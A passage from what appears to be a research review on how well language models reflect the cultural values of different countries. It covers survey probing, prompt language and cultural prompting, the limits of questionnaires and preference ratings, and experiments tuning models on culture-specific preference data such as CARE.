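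Other studies give little support to the idea that a model's country of origin determines its values. Luther and Brown found that DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest to US values of the models they tested, and that DeepSeek's models were the furthest from Chinese values. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 ranked countries much as GPT-4 did, with no special closeness to China.

#### A benchmark of preferences about answers

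*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 23,763 test items, but they are all based on feedback from 1,396 people, who were born in 74 countries or regions. GPT-4o turned each person's feedback into new questions, each with one answer that fits the person's preferences and one that doesn't. Each tested model is given the person's profile and a question, and three AI judges decide whether its answer fits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79% of items, GPT-4o on 71% and DeepSeek-V3 on 63%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were also among the judges, but a human reviewer agreed with the judges' verdict in 86.5% of 200 sampled cases.

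The five models scored between 83% and 95% for Portugal but between 5.6% and 27.8% for Brazil. The samples are tiny. The two Brazilian figures equal one and five successes out of 18, and the average participant contributed 17 items, so the result for Brazil could come from a single person. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the scores as national results.

The benchmark's "values" also differ from those in the WVS, because they are qualities that a person may want in a chatbot's answer: creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. A Brazilian user who likes creative replies and a Portuguese user who likes factual ones might agree completely about family and religion. So the benchmark can show that a model serves some users badly, but not that it has the wrong cultural values for them.

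Liang and colleagues also used the items to train Llama 2 and Qwen models with DPO. They measured how reliably the models assigned a higher probability to the fitting answer than to the other one. For people not included in the training data, scores rose from about 27% to between 78% and 89%. On an outside set of preferences, the models gained only one or two points. They probably learned mostly to distinguish the two kinds of answers that GPT-4o wrote.

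#### Morals drawn from stories

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the moral of a story instead of using a questionnaire, because readers can draw different lessons from the same events. One reader may learn from the fable of the ant and the grasshopper that hard work pays off, and another that those with plenty should share. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages and collected 588 morals, three per version, from people in the country matching each language. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from that country.

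The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for stories were closer in meaning to the average person's moral than two people's morals were to each other, because people's morals varied more and the models' stayed near the middle. The two models also repeated themselves far more across languages than people did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its moral in 12 of the 14 languages. The models favoured widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and used rarer ones such as power and hedonism less.

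The morals people wrote differed very little between cultures in this study. Morals from different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and morals from the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the variety the models lost was therefore variety among individuals. Wu and Piper had excluded about 12% of the human morals because they looked AI-written, which could have exaggerated the gap between people and models, but the results held when they put those morals back.

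Readers didn't seem to mind that GPT-4o's morals were nearly the same in all 14 languages. In more than 2,100 comparisons, people slightly preferred human-written morals from their own culture to those from other cultures, but they preferred GPT-4o's to both. User ratings may therefore fail to reveal a cultural mismatch, because each reader sees only one polished moral and can't compare it with those in other languages.

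### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Asking in Hindi instead of English seems the most natural way to get an answer suited to India. An early study, *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), gave Hofstede's questions to six models and found that rewording a prompt within one language changed little, while switching languages changed the models' values notably. Two later studies appear to disagree about whether this works:

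- Liu and colleagues report that switching to a country's language was effective in more than 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method.
- Negru and colleagues found mostly no significant change when they switched between English and Chinese.

Differences in the models tested can't explain much of this, because three of the four models in the second study (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1) also appear in the first. The results for those three agree quite well. With no other steering, switching to Chinese produced a statistically significant rise in DeepSeek-R1's score for China, from 0.817 to 0.850. Llama 3's rise from 0.824 to 0.831 and Qwen's from 0.827 to 0.844 were not significant. Negru and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 changed most clearly.

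Much of the conflict comes from how the two papers count. The 82% figure appears to include improvements of any size. In the detailed results for China and Germany, changing only the language helped in 15 of 16 cases, but the effect was significant in only seven. Changing the language raised the score for China by 0.024 on average, equivalent to moving about 7% of answers by one step on a four-point question.

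Negru and colleagues, by contrast, had little chance of detecting small effects because they had only 24 to 116 relevant statements for each dimension. When they switched GPT-4.1 to Chinese, its indulgence score moved by 0.32 on a scale from −2 to 2, and its uncertainty-avoidance score moved by 0.26. They list only the second, smaller change as significant. With so few statements, a non-significant result is weak evidence that language has no effect.

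The items differ too. The WVS has official translations that interviewers have used with people, whereas Negru and colleagues used Google Translate and had no Chinese speaker check the result. Some of their statements concern the American Electoral College or Brexit, and it's unclear what a Chinese answer to those should be.

The metrics also differ, because Liu and colleagues measured whether a model moved closer to a particular country's values, while Negru and colleagues measured whether it moved at all. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of unequal power fell significantly, from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese. But people in China accept unequal power more than Americans do, so the switch to Chinese moved the model further from their views.

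Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested how much prompts change models' answers and whether the changes bring them closer to the answers of people in the relevant country. Changing the prompt's language altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but the changes had little to do with how countries differ. When only the language changed and the prompt asked for a general human perspective, the correlation with people across countries averaged 0.10 on Hofstede's dimensions and 0.23 on the World Values Survey questions. In one case, models prompted in Chinese matched German respondents slightly better than models prompted in German did (0.81 against 0.76).

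This suggests another reason to be cautious about the 82%. A model's answers could move closer to China's simply because the model spreads them more evenly when prompted in Chinese, which might also bring them closer to many other countries' answers. A good control would check whether Chinese prompts also move the model's answers closer to Germany's or Brazil's.

Wu and Piper found no benefit from local-language prompts in their story test. With these prompts, GPT-4o and Gemini both wrote longer morals that were more closely tied to plot details and less similar to those local readers had written. Gemini's morals also varied more across languages, while GPT-4o's varied less.

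Changing the language of a prompt is also a poor way to control which values a model expresses, even where it has an effect. Tao and colleagues point out that countries with different values share languages such as Arabic and Spanish, and that many people have to write in English at work without wanting American values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of advice on personal dilemmas for people in ten countries, could not test the effect of language for Nigeria because English is the official language there.

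### Naming the culture

Cultural prompting avoids that problem, since a developer can name any country in any language. In the best-known test, Tao and colleagues repeated their ten questions, this time telling each model that it was an average person born and living in a given country. The test is now mainly of historical interest because it covers GPT models released between 2020 and 2024. In later papers, Luther and Brown cite it to show both the promise of cultural prompting and models' difficulties with Eastern cultures, while Rigouts Terryn and Bulté stress that prompting was sometimes counterproductive.

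The original figures support each of these summaries, because the model that improved for more countries had the smaller average improvement. With GPT-4o, prompting brought the model closer to 71% of countries and cut the average distance by about a third, from 2.42 to 1.57. With the much older and weaker GPT-3, prompting helped 80% of countries but cut the average distance only from 2.39 to 2.11. Judged only by the share of countries that improved, prompting would seem to have worked better on GPT-3.

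Results for individual countries were also mixed. A one-sentence prompt cut GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, a large improvement. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48. Its distance from Taiwan, already large, rose from 2.40 to 3.94. GPT-4o's default answers were already very close to those of Finns, so almost any change would have increased the distance, but a model that represented Finnish values accurately would have kept its answers about the same.

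#### Newer models

Luther and Brown tested cultural prompts for six countries on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They generated 50 completed questionnaires for each model and country, then added up the differences between the model's and the country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. With the prompts, seven of the eight models moved closer to the countries' scores overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792, a drop of 24% (the paper reports 31%, but that divides the drop by 792 instead of 1,037). Llama 3.1 moved further away for five of the six countries.

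Across all eight models, prompting reduced the distance for India by 22%, Japan by 19%, China by 17% and the United States by 13%. Japan and China remained poor matches because they had started so far away. The distance increased by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Every model told to answer as a French person gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French.

Newer models were not consistently better at this. GPT-4, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, had the lowest total distance under cultural prompting. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 changed their answers the most from one country to the next, and Luther and Brown think the changes were too large.

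These distances are fragile for two reasons. First, Hofstede's formulas multiply differences between average answers by large weights. For example, a one-point change in the average answer to a single question, on a five-point scale, changes the individualism score by 35 points. Luther and Brown found that one or two questions accounted for most of the variation on each dimension. Second, the formulas include a constant that researchers can set, and Hofstede published his country scores without stating which constant he used. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of each scale at 50. A different choice would change every distance in their study and could change which country a model is closest to. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoided absolute distances for this reason.

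#### Language and culture together

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models' answers matched those of each country best when an English prompt asked for the perspective of, say, a Turkish person. The correlations averaged 0.53 on Hofstede's dimensions and 0.44 on the WVS questions, compared with 0.28 and 0.38 when the same instruction was given in Turkish and the other local languages. The ranking of prompts was very stable across the ten models. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that the improvement comes from naming the culture, and that changing the language can even obscure it.

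That conclusion depends partly on the measure. The table below shows the other correlation, averaged over the models, which compares the whole profile of WVS answers within each country.

| Country | Local language only | Local language, culture named | English, culture named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
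| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On this measure, prompting in the local language and naming the culture works better than prompting in English for China, India, Brazil and Japan. A developer who wants a model to tell countries apart should probably write the instruction in English. A developer building a product only for China or India has some reason to use the local language too, and should test both.

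Liu and colleagues also combined the two methods. Averaged over the eight models they tested, switching to Chinese and telling the model in English to answer as a Chinese person were about equally effective, with scores of 0.837 and 0.836. Using both gave 0.859. But the newest model, GPT-5, behaved more like the models Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested. Switching to Chinese alone raised its score from 0.835 to 0.860, naming the country in English raised it to 0.895, and doing both added almost nothing to that. For Germany, switching the language alone made no improvement. If newer models generally respond more to an explicit instruction than to the language around it, prompt language will matter less over time, though one model is weak evidence of a trend. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026.

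Liu and colleagues also improved scores by showing a model five examples of how a country's people had answered other questions. With those examples and the local language, the average score rose to 0.877 for China and 0.890 for Germany, the best results for both countries. This still takes little effort, but it requires a survey of the community, which many communities smaller than a country don't have.

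No prompt closed the gap between the countries in the table. With the best prompt for each, the models matched Germany at 0.85 and India at 0.33. When they answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and at 0.67 with those of Germans. The models matched Indian respondents best, at 0.57, when asked to answer for the Arab world. They may give strongly traditional answers only for Arab personas, and a milder version of their usual answers for Indian ones.

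### Values or stereotypes

A prompt can improve a model's score by drawing on accurate knowledge of a country or on a caricature that happens to shift the model's answers in the right direction. Some caricatures are obvious. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, its answer was to lead bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade".

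Cultural prompts worked best on questions about the importance of religion, casual sex and sex before marriage, where correlations with people's answers sometimes reached 0.8 or more. Countries are well known to differ on these questions, and the differences are large, which makes them easier for any method to reproduce. The prompts did badly on the importance of politics, where countries differ little (a coefficient of variation of 0.10). When the models answered in English for different cultures, their answers varied more than twice as much (0.24) and correlated negatively with people's answers, meaning that the models tended to rate politics as more important for cultures where people rate it as less important.

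On the most contested moral questions, the same models made countries too similar. The coefficient of variation for abortion was 0.45 among people and 0.18 among models with an English cultural prompt. The models seem to stay close to their tolerant defaults on moral issues, perhaps partly because of safety training, and to guess where they have little information, so their errors don't appear to come from a simple tendency to exaggerate.

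Japan is another example of missing knowledge. It scores very high on Hofstede's masculinity dimension, which covers competition and achievement as well as gender roles. The models that Luther and Brown tested gave it low scores, and naming Japan in the prompt did not change those scores.

A persona also tends to give one answer for a whole country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté repeated each prompt 12 times, mostly with settings that allow random variation, and on average 87% of the replies to a prompt were identical. Twelve real Indians would rarely agree so much about abortion or the importance of work. Even an accurate persona could therefore give the woman with the ageing father only a typical view, without showing how many of her neighbours disagree.

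Asking for percentages may avoid part of this problem. GPT-5 did poorly in Luther and Brown's study, where it played Chinese respondents one at a time, but it scored highest of any model for China when Liu and colleagues named the country and asked for the full spread of answers. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and measures. Still, the results fit earlier research, cited by Liu and colleagues, showing that models describe a population's opinions more accurately than they act them out. A chatbot that told a user how Indian families divide over care homes, and why, might represent those families better than one that tried to answer as an Indian.

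## How well surveys and ratings capture a community's values

Survey comparisons like those in the previous section assume that a model answers in roughly the same way however researchers word the question, that its answers are some guide to the advice it will give, and that questionnaires capture what matters to people when they face a real decision. None of these assumptions holds very well. The broad finding that models lean towards self-expression values has survived the checks so far, but precise claims about one model's position are much less reliable.

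### How much the format matters

*Randomness, Not Representation*, the best-known test of whether models answer consistently, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 opinion questions that pollsters had asked in 15 countries. It varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-point question. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that on average. But the 0.114 summarizes all 180 questions, so a format effect that exceeds it could still be much smaller than the gap between countries on religion or sexuality, where people differ most.

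The researchers also tested preferences that models reveal indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the five models rated the versions. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the results on long-term versus short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted those on power distance by only 0.015. It's hard to call a cultural leaning a property of the model if it depends on whether the model is asked for reasons, although that isn't a trivial change, since it lets the model think before it rates.

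A single formatting choice can create or remove a study's main finding. In an earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between lives in different countries and reported that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When later given a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. Choosing that option may be a trained habit, so neither result shows how the model would act if it had to allocate real aid.

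When *Randomness, Not Representation* tested cultural prompting, models that answered for a named country were about six times as far from people's answers as the countries were from each other, and about twice as far with an automatically optimised prompt. Part of this gap probably arises because national averages lie close together near the middle of the scale, while a model has to pick one option, as a single respondent does. One German respondent could easily be further from the German average than the French average is. When Liu and colleagues compared whole distributions of opinion instead, naming the country usually helped. *Randomness, Not Representation* recommends that evaluators register their methods in advance, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result. It doesn't conclude that cultural evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

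In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models, most of them small, Tao and colleagues' ten questions. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between 30 wordings of the instructions, then divided the sum by the spread of average answers across the models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. The problem is less serious than this count suggests, because the ratio is based on differences between models, not between countries. If all models held similar values, even small fluctuations would push the ratio above 1.

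The results on the cultural map are easier to interpret. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one small Mistral model by up to 2.4 units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study, but barely moved a small Qwen model. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Even so, ten of the twelve models landed on the self-expression side of the map under neutral instructions. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. Llama 3.1 8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that best distinguish cultures.

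A model's measured closeness to a population also depends on how its answers are generated. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small models on the World Values Survey (WVS). When a Mistral model reasoned first and chose its words with some randomness, its answers had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from Americans' answers. When it always wrote the most likely next word, the difference rose to 0.188. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

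People's answers to different questions go together in patterns. Someone who wants a stronger role for religion, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral model scored well, but its answers followed a more rigid pattern, which differed from the American one far more than the patterns of any two human populations in the study differed from each other. So a model can match a country's averages without reproducing the combinations of views that its people hold.

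Format doesn't always have the largest effect on results. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) repeated its analysis for six prompt templates and found that the choice of template seemed to have a small effect compared with the kind of population the models were simulating. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), models said whether they agreed with each of 56 values, and seven of eight prompt wordings usually led to the same answer. However, a choice between agreeing and disagreeing leaves less room for variation than a ten-point scale.

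Even when a model answers a questionnaire consistently, its answers may not measure what the designers intended. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47% of the variation between models. Questionnaires about different traits may therefore partly measure the same general tendency.

### From stated values to advice

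A model's survey answers are a poor guide to the advice it will give the woman deciding about her father. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) took questions from the WVS and had GPT-4-turbo write everyday scenarios in which people with different answers should act differently. In one scenario very close to hers, a spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes an assisted living facility nearby. Preparing a room is supposed to follow from the belief that family is very important. Models rated each action, and in most cases the ratings correlated with their survey answers at only 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one.

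The scenarios explain some of this weakness. A daughter who cares deeply about family might well choose a good facility nearby, so rating that option highly doesn't contradict the survey answer. The models tested were also fairly old open models. But the ambiguity in the scenarios is a problem for developers too, because a model that scores higher on the importance of family could still recommend either option.

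*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation for the gap. Questionnaire items contain obvious clues to the value they measure, so a model can recognise that value and give a socially desirable answer. Ordinary users' questions contain far fewer clues. The researchers calculated how likely eight open models were to give various value-laden replies to users' questions, and the resulting value profiles didn't match those from questionnaires.

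According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), *Mind the Value-Action Gap* also found a substantial gap between models' stated values and the actions they chose. But the size of such a gap depends on the answer format. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), when models could answer neutrally while stating their values, those values matched their forced choices in scenarios much better. When the scenarios themselves allowed neutral answers, many models kept choosing "depends", and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below.

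Differences between models on a questionnaire may also disappear in practice. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models from different regions on scenarios about work, money and other areas of life, and found almost identical distributions of values. *AI Revealed Preferences* had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and also found similar preferences, although choosing between tasks is very different from advising someone on a family matter.

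### Asking people about values in concrete situations

Most of these studies take the human survey data as given. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well questionnaires and ratings capture people's own values. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people (924 in the detailed breakdown) in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 in each country.

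The researchers recruited through local annotation companies because the research platform Prolific had only dozens of potential participants in China and Singapore. Applicants had to show a sustained connection to the culture through a combination of nationality, residence, language, family background and self-described identity. They also needed some familiarity with language models. Among those who qualified, the researchers prioritized people from underrepresented groups, defined by age, gender and region, or by ethnicity in Singapore. They aimed to cover the variety within each country and don't claim their samples are nationally representative.

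Participants completed Hofstede's 24 questions and a 21-item questionnaire on ten basic values from Schwartz's theory. They then chose questions that people might ask a chatbot. For each question, they selected and ranked the values that should decide the answer, wrote an answer, and listed replies that would be inappropriate. They did this once from their own perspective and once based on what they believed their community expects. The dataset contains 6,402 of these annotated situations.

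Models played a large part in choosing the questions. GPT-5.2 screened candidates from chat logs and earlier datasets, and a question was kept only if models playing members of different cultures gave clearly different answers. Participants then used only the questions they considered important, realistic and distinctive of their culture. Participants may therefore never have seen questions that people disagree on but that the models answered similarly. Models also generated the lists of values that participants chose from, although participants could add their own.

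#### Personal values and perceived norms

One question was whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. Answering for the community, a Singaporean participant ranked modesty first, followed by rewarding competence and keeping social harmony. In their own ranking, the same participant put rewarding competence first, then personal growth and being genuine, and left out modesty and harmony.

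Across the samples, personal values and perceived community values were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues see uses for both. Asking people about their community's values is an efficient way to learn its widely recognised expectations, but their answers may exaggerate the most visible norms, repeat stereotypes, and lag behind changes in what people privately think.

Existing data collections rarely distinguish people's own values from the norms they perceive around them. The World Values Survey (WVS) mostly asks for respondents' own views, whereas the raters in Guo and colleagues' CARE dataset judged how well answers met local expectations. A model tuned on perceived norms and tested on personal values could score poorly even if it had learned its training data perfectly. The distinction could also change the advice a model gives. Suppose a woman asks for advice about a care home,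 and most of her neighbours would privately accept one, but each believes that the others would disapprove. A model tuned on perceived norms would press her to follow a rule that few of them endorse.

#### Groups within a culture

On the Schwartz questionnaire, which participants answered on a scale from 0 to 5, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 points, and cultures differed by an average of 0.354. A model tuned mainly on young city-dwellers could therefore misrepresent older people in the same culture almost as badly as a model tuned on a neighbouring country would.

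This comparison probably makes culture look less important than it is. Small groups have noisier averages, which increases the measured distances between them. All four countries are also Asian, and three share Confucian influences, so adding Sweden or Nigeria might well have raised the figure for cultures. The result is good evidence that a sample needs to cover a community broadly, but weak evidence about how much culture matters worldwide.

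#### From a questionnaire to a decision

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a person's questionnaire predicts which values that person puts first in a concrete situation. For example, if a woman's questionnaire places tradition above self-direction, but she ranks self-direction higher when deciding about her father, the questionnaire has ordered that pair wrongly. Across all pairs of values, participants' questionnaires gave the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from people with very different profiles were less accurate, so a person's own answers do contain some information, but very little.

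The true connection may be stronger than this suggests, because the questionnaire has only about two items for each value and GPT-5.4 had to assign every value that participants selected to one of Schwartz's ten. The test also starts after a person has decided which values are relevant, so it can't show whether the questionnaire predicts that decision. There is no upper limit to compare the 53% with, such as how well a person's ranking in one situation predicts their ranking in a similar one. But these limitations don't make a general questionnaire a good source of training data for advice.

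The order of values also changed with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity 20% of the total weight and self-direction 15%. On personal life choices, they gave self-direction 36% and conformity 12%. Some of this reversal may come from the lists of values, since a question about life choices naturally has more options about autonomy. But the pattern is plausible, and it makes a single profile of "Korean values" or "Chinese values" hard to use. The care-home question concerns both family duty and the woman's choices about her own life, and a general profile wouldn't specify which order of values a model should apply.

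### When models stand in for members

Because recruiting people is expensive, some developers use models to simulate members of a community and treat the models' answers as data. In Yao and colleagues' tests, random samples of real participants, some as small as a fifth of the total, matched the full group more closely than the simulations did. The comparison favours the human samples somewhat, because each one is part of the full group. Still, a substantial gap remained when the models were given cultural or demographic instructions, and even when they were tuned on data from a single country.

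The simulated members varied less across demographic profiles than real groups did, although some of the variation among real groups is probably sampling noise. The simulations were also closer to adults under 45 than to older people. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than those from smaller groups, such as Eurasians.

In nearly every culture, the simulations matched perceived community norms better than personal values, even though the models were instructed to give the personal judgment of an individual with a given age, gender and background. This is probably because people write more about what their society expects than about their private doubts, so the training data contains more of it. A developer who uses such simulations to generate "Japanese preferences" will mostly get a description of Japanese norms.

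Cultural and demographic instructions brought the major commercial models' answers closer to people's on Hofstede's questionnaire, but didn't consistently help on open-ended questions. This is a reason to be cautious about cultural prompting in general, since most of the evidence that it works comes from questionnaires.

### What a preference rating records

Preference data records people's reactions to actual answers instead of abstract statements, so it may seem to avoid the problems of questionnaires. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced one such collection, PRISM, for studying disagreement across cultures. It contains feedback from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. They first described their backgrounds, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. As *PRISM-X* (2026) explains, they then wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four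 models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

Yao and colleagues examined why participants preferred some replies to others. They selected 200 people who had held several conversations about values or controversial subjects, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the reasons in their written feedback. The table shows how often each reason came up in 775 conversations, though a person could give several reasons.

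| Reason for preferring a reply | Share of feedback |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluent writing | 17.4% |
| Several viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the user's values | 11.4% |

People didn't consistently mention values more often when the two replies in a pair differed more in the values they expressed. They mentioned values 5.7% of the time for the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, 15.5% and 13.9% for the middle two quarters, and 10.4% for the quarter with the largest differences.

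The 11.4% probably understates the influence of values, because people don't always know why they like an answer, and one that fits their values may strike them as helpful. But the conversations were about values and controversies, where agreement should matter most, so the share is presumably lower in ordinary preference data about emails and code.

A weak signal can still be useful if there is enough data. Suppose a community wants the father to stay with his family, and 11.4% of its raters' choices depend only on this, while the rest depend only on quality. If neither kind of answer is better written on average, the family-care answer wins 11.4% plus half of the remaining 88.6%, or about 56% of comparisons. With the formula and setting from the earlier 60–40 example (β = 0.1), a fully tuned model would recommend family care about 91% of the time.

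Now suppose the care-home answer is better written in 60% of pairs, perhaps because the model that drafts the answers was trained on more advice of that kind. Family care then wins 11.4% plus 40% of 88.6%, or about 47%, and the tuned model recommends it only about 22% of the time. The model learns to favor care homes even though every rater whose choice depended on values wanted family care. This happens whenever the care-home answer is better written in more than about 56% of pairs, and recruiting more raters wouldn't help.

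Random noise in ratings is therefore less dangerous than a link between an answer's quality and the values it expresses. Developers could weaken that link by building pairs of answers that are equally good but take different sides, much as Bhatia and colleagues did to get DPO to shift models' stances. They could also ask raters to judge an answer's values separately from its quality.

### Asking for the values directly

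Yao and colleagues prefer to have people rank the values behind an answer, partly because people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. For example, two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours shouldn't pressure residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other ranked people's freedom to choose first. Their answers alone wouldn't show that they might well disagree about a government campaign to save electricity.

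To check whether the rankings were informative, the researchers had a model judge how well each participant's written answer fitted their ranking. The model rated 95.3% of answers as consistent with the selected values, but only 34.9% as clearly reflecting their order. When the researchers swapped the top two values, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%, which suggests that the rankings contain information about people's answers. However, the high agreement is partly due to the instructions, which told participants to base their answers on the values they had just ranked.

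The rankings were most alike among people from the same culture who answered questions on the same topic. Even within one culture, they differed more between topics, so a developer would need rankings for family care, work, religion and many other subjects, from a broad sample of each community. Local companies charged about $15 an hour per participant in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. Yao and colleagues didn't train a model on the rankings, so it's unclear whether training on them would produce better advice than training on ordinary preference data.

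## Experiments comparing culture-specific and generic preference data

Researchers have trained models on ordinary preference data from particular cultures, but nobody has yet shown whether training on people's value rankings improves a model. In the most direct comparison, culture-specific data usually improved small models more than generic data did, though the difference was often small. The tests mostly measured knowledge and manners, and the strongest general models scored higher than the tuned small models without any cultural tuning of their own.

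### CARE against three generic datasets

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of data using CARE, their collection of 3,490 questions and about 31,700 responses rated by native speakers. They set aside 150 questions each on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture for testing and built training pairs from the rest. They used DPO to tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs, and tuned other copies of the same models on generic data.

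The researchers used three generic datasets. UltraFeedback and OpenOrca are English collections, which they used in machine-translated form. GPT-4 ranked the answers in UltraFeedback, while in OpenOrca's pairs GPT-4's answer is assumed to be better than Llama's. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 has prompts and answers originally written in Chinese and Japanese, with human judgments. For the test, GPT-4o scored each model's answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human-written reference answers. The table shows the average scores for the two cultures with UltraFeedback data.

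| Model | Questions | Untuned | UltraFeedback | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chinese | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabic | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Chinese | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arabic | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Mistral 7B | Chinese | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
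| Mistral 7B | Arabic | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 |

Tuning Llama on CARE worked much better than tuning it on UltraFeedback for Chinese questions, but no better for Arabic ones. Across all three cultures and all three generic datasets, CARE beat the best generic alternative in 10 of 12 combinations of model and culture, by an average of 0.22 points. Tuning on CARE also raised the score in all 12 combinations, whereas generic tuning lowered it in 15 of 28 runs.

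Many of these differences could be noise. If two versions of a model typically differ by about 2 points on a single question, the average difference over 150 questions has a standard error of about 0.16. A gap would need to exceed roughly 0.3 to be distinguishable from noise, and only three of the 12 do (Llama on Chinese and Japanese questions, and Gemma on Chinese ones). The consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than most of the individual gaps.

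#### How much data each side had

Only some of the generic datasets were 3 to 17 times larger than CARE, the range Guo and colleagues give. For Chinese, CARE had 1,513 training questions, compared with about 1,700 pairs from UltraFeedback, 2,000 from OpenOrca and 1,100 from HelpSteer3. For Arabic, it had 644, compared with 2,000 or 2,100, the source of the threefold difference. The seventeenfold difference is between CARE's 757 Japanese questions and OpenOrca's 12,900 pairs, but HelpSteer3 had only about 200 Japanese pairs.

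The Chinese result is a fairly good comparison, with datasets of roughly equal size. The Arabic result looks better for CARE once dataset size is considered, because Llama did as well with CARE as with generic data while training on a third as many pairs.

#### What made the difference

CARE differs from the generic datasets in its questions, its language and its judges, so any of these could explain its advantage. HelpSteer3's Chinese pairs were also judged by humans and weren't translated, yet training on them lowered the Chinese scores of three of the four models. Untranslated text and human judgment therefore don't seem to be enough to raise these scores without cultural questions.

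The native speakers' ratings may matter less than the questions. Guo and colleagues also tried MAPO, in which a model writes its own answers to CARE's questions and a translation model's scores determine which answers to prefer. Averaged over the 12 combinations, MAPO raised scores by 0.27 points, compared with 0.38 for DPO on the native speakers' ratings. But most of that gain came from Llama, and MAPO lowered some of the other models' scores, so the ratings seem to make tuning more reliable.

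CARE also had an advantage because its test questions came from the same sources as its training questions. The researchers checked for this effect on two other cultural benchmarks. CARE tuning improved most models on those too, except on the Arabic part of one.

Tuning didn't always beat a good prompt. Guo and colleagues tried telling the untuned models to think step by step, or to answer as a native of the culture. The better of these two prompts beat CARE tuning without a special prompt in 5 of the 12 combinations. Qwen, for example, scored 7.94 on Chinese questions when told to answer as a Chinese person, and 7.61 after tuning. This comparison favors prompting because the better prompt was picked after the scores were known. The native-speaker prompt also sometimes hurt, cutting Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07. Still, a developer should try a few prompts before paying for annotators.

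### When cultural tuning helped

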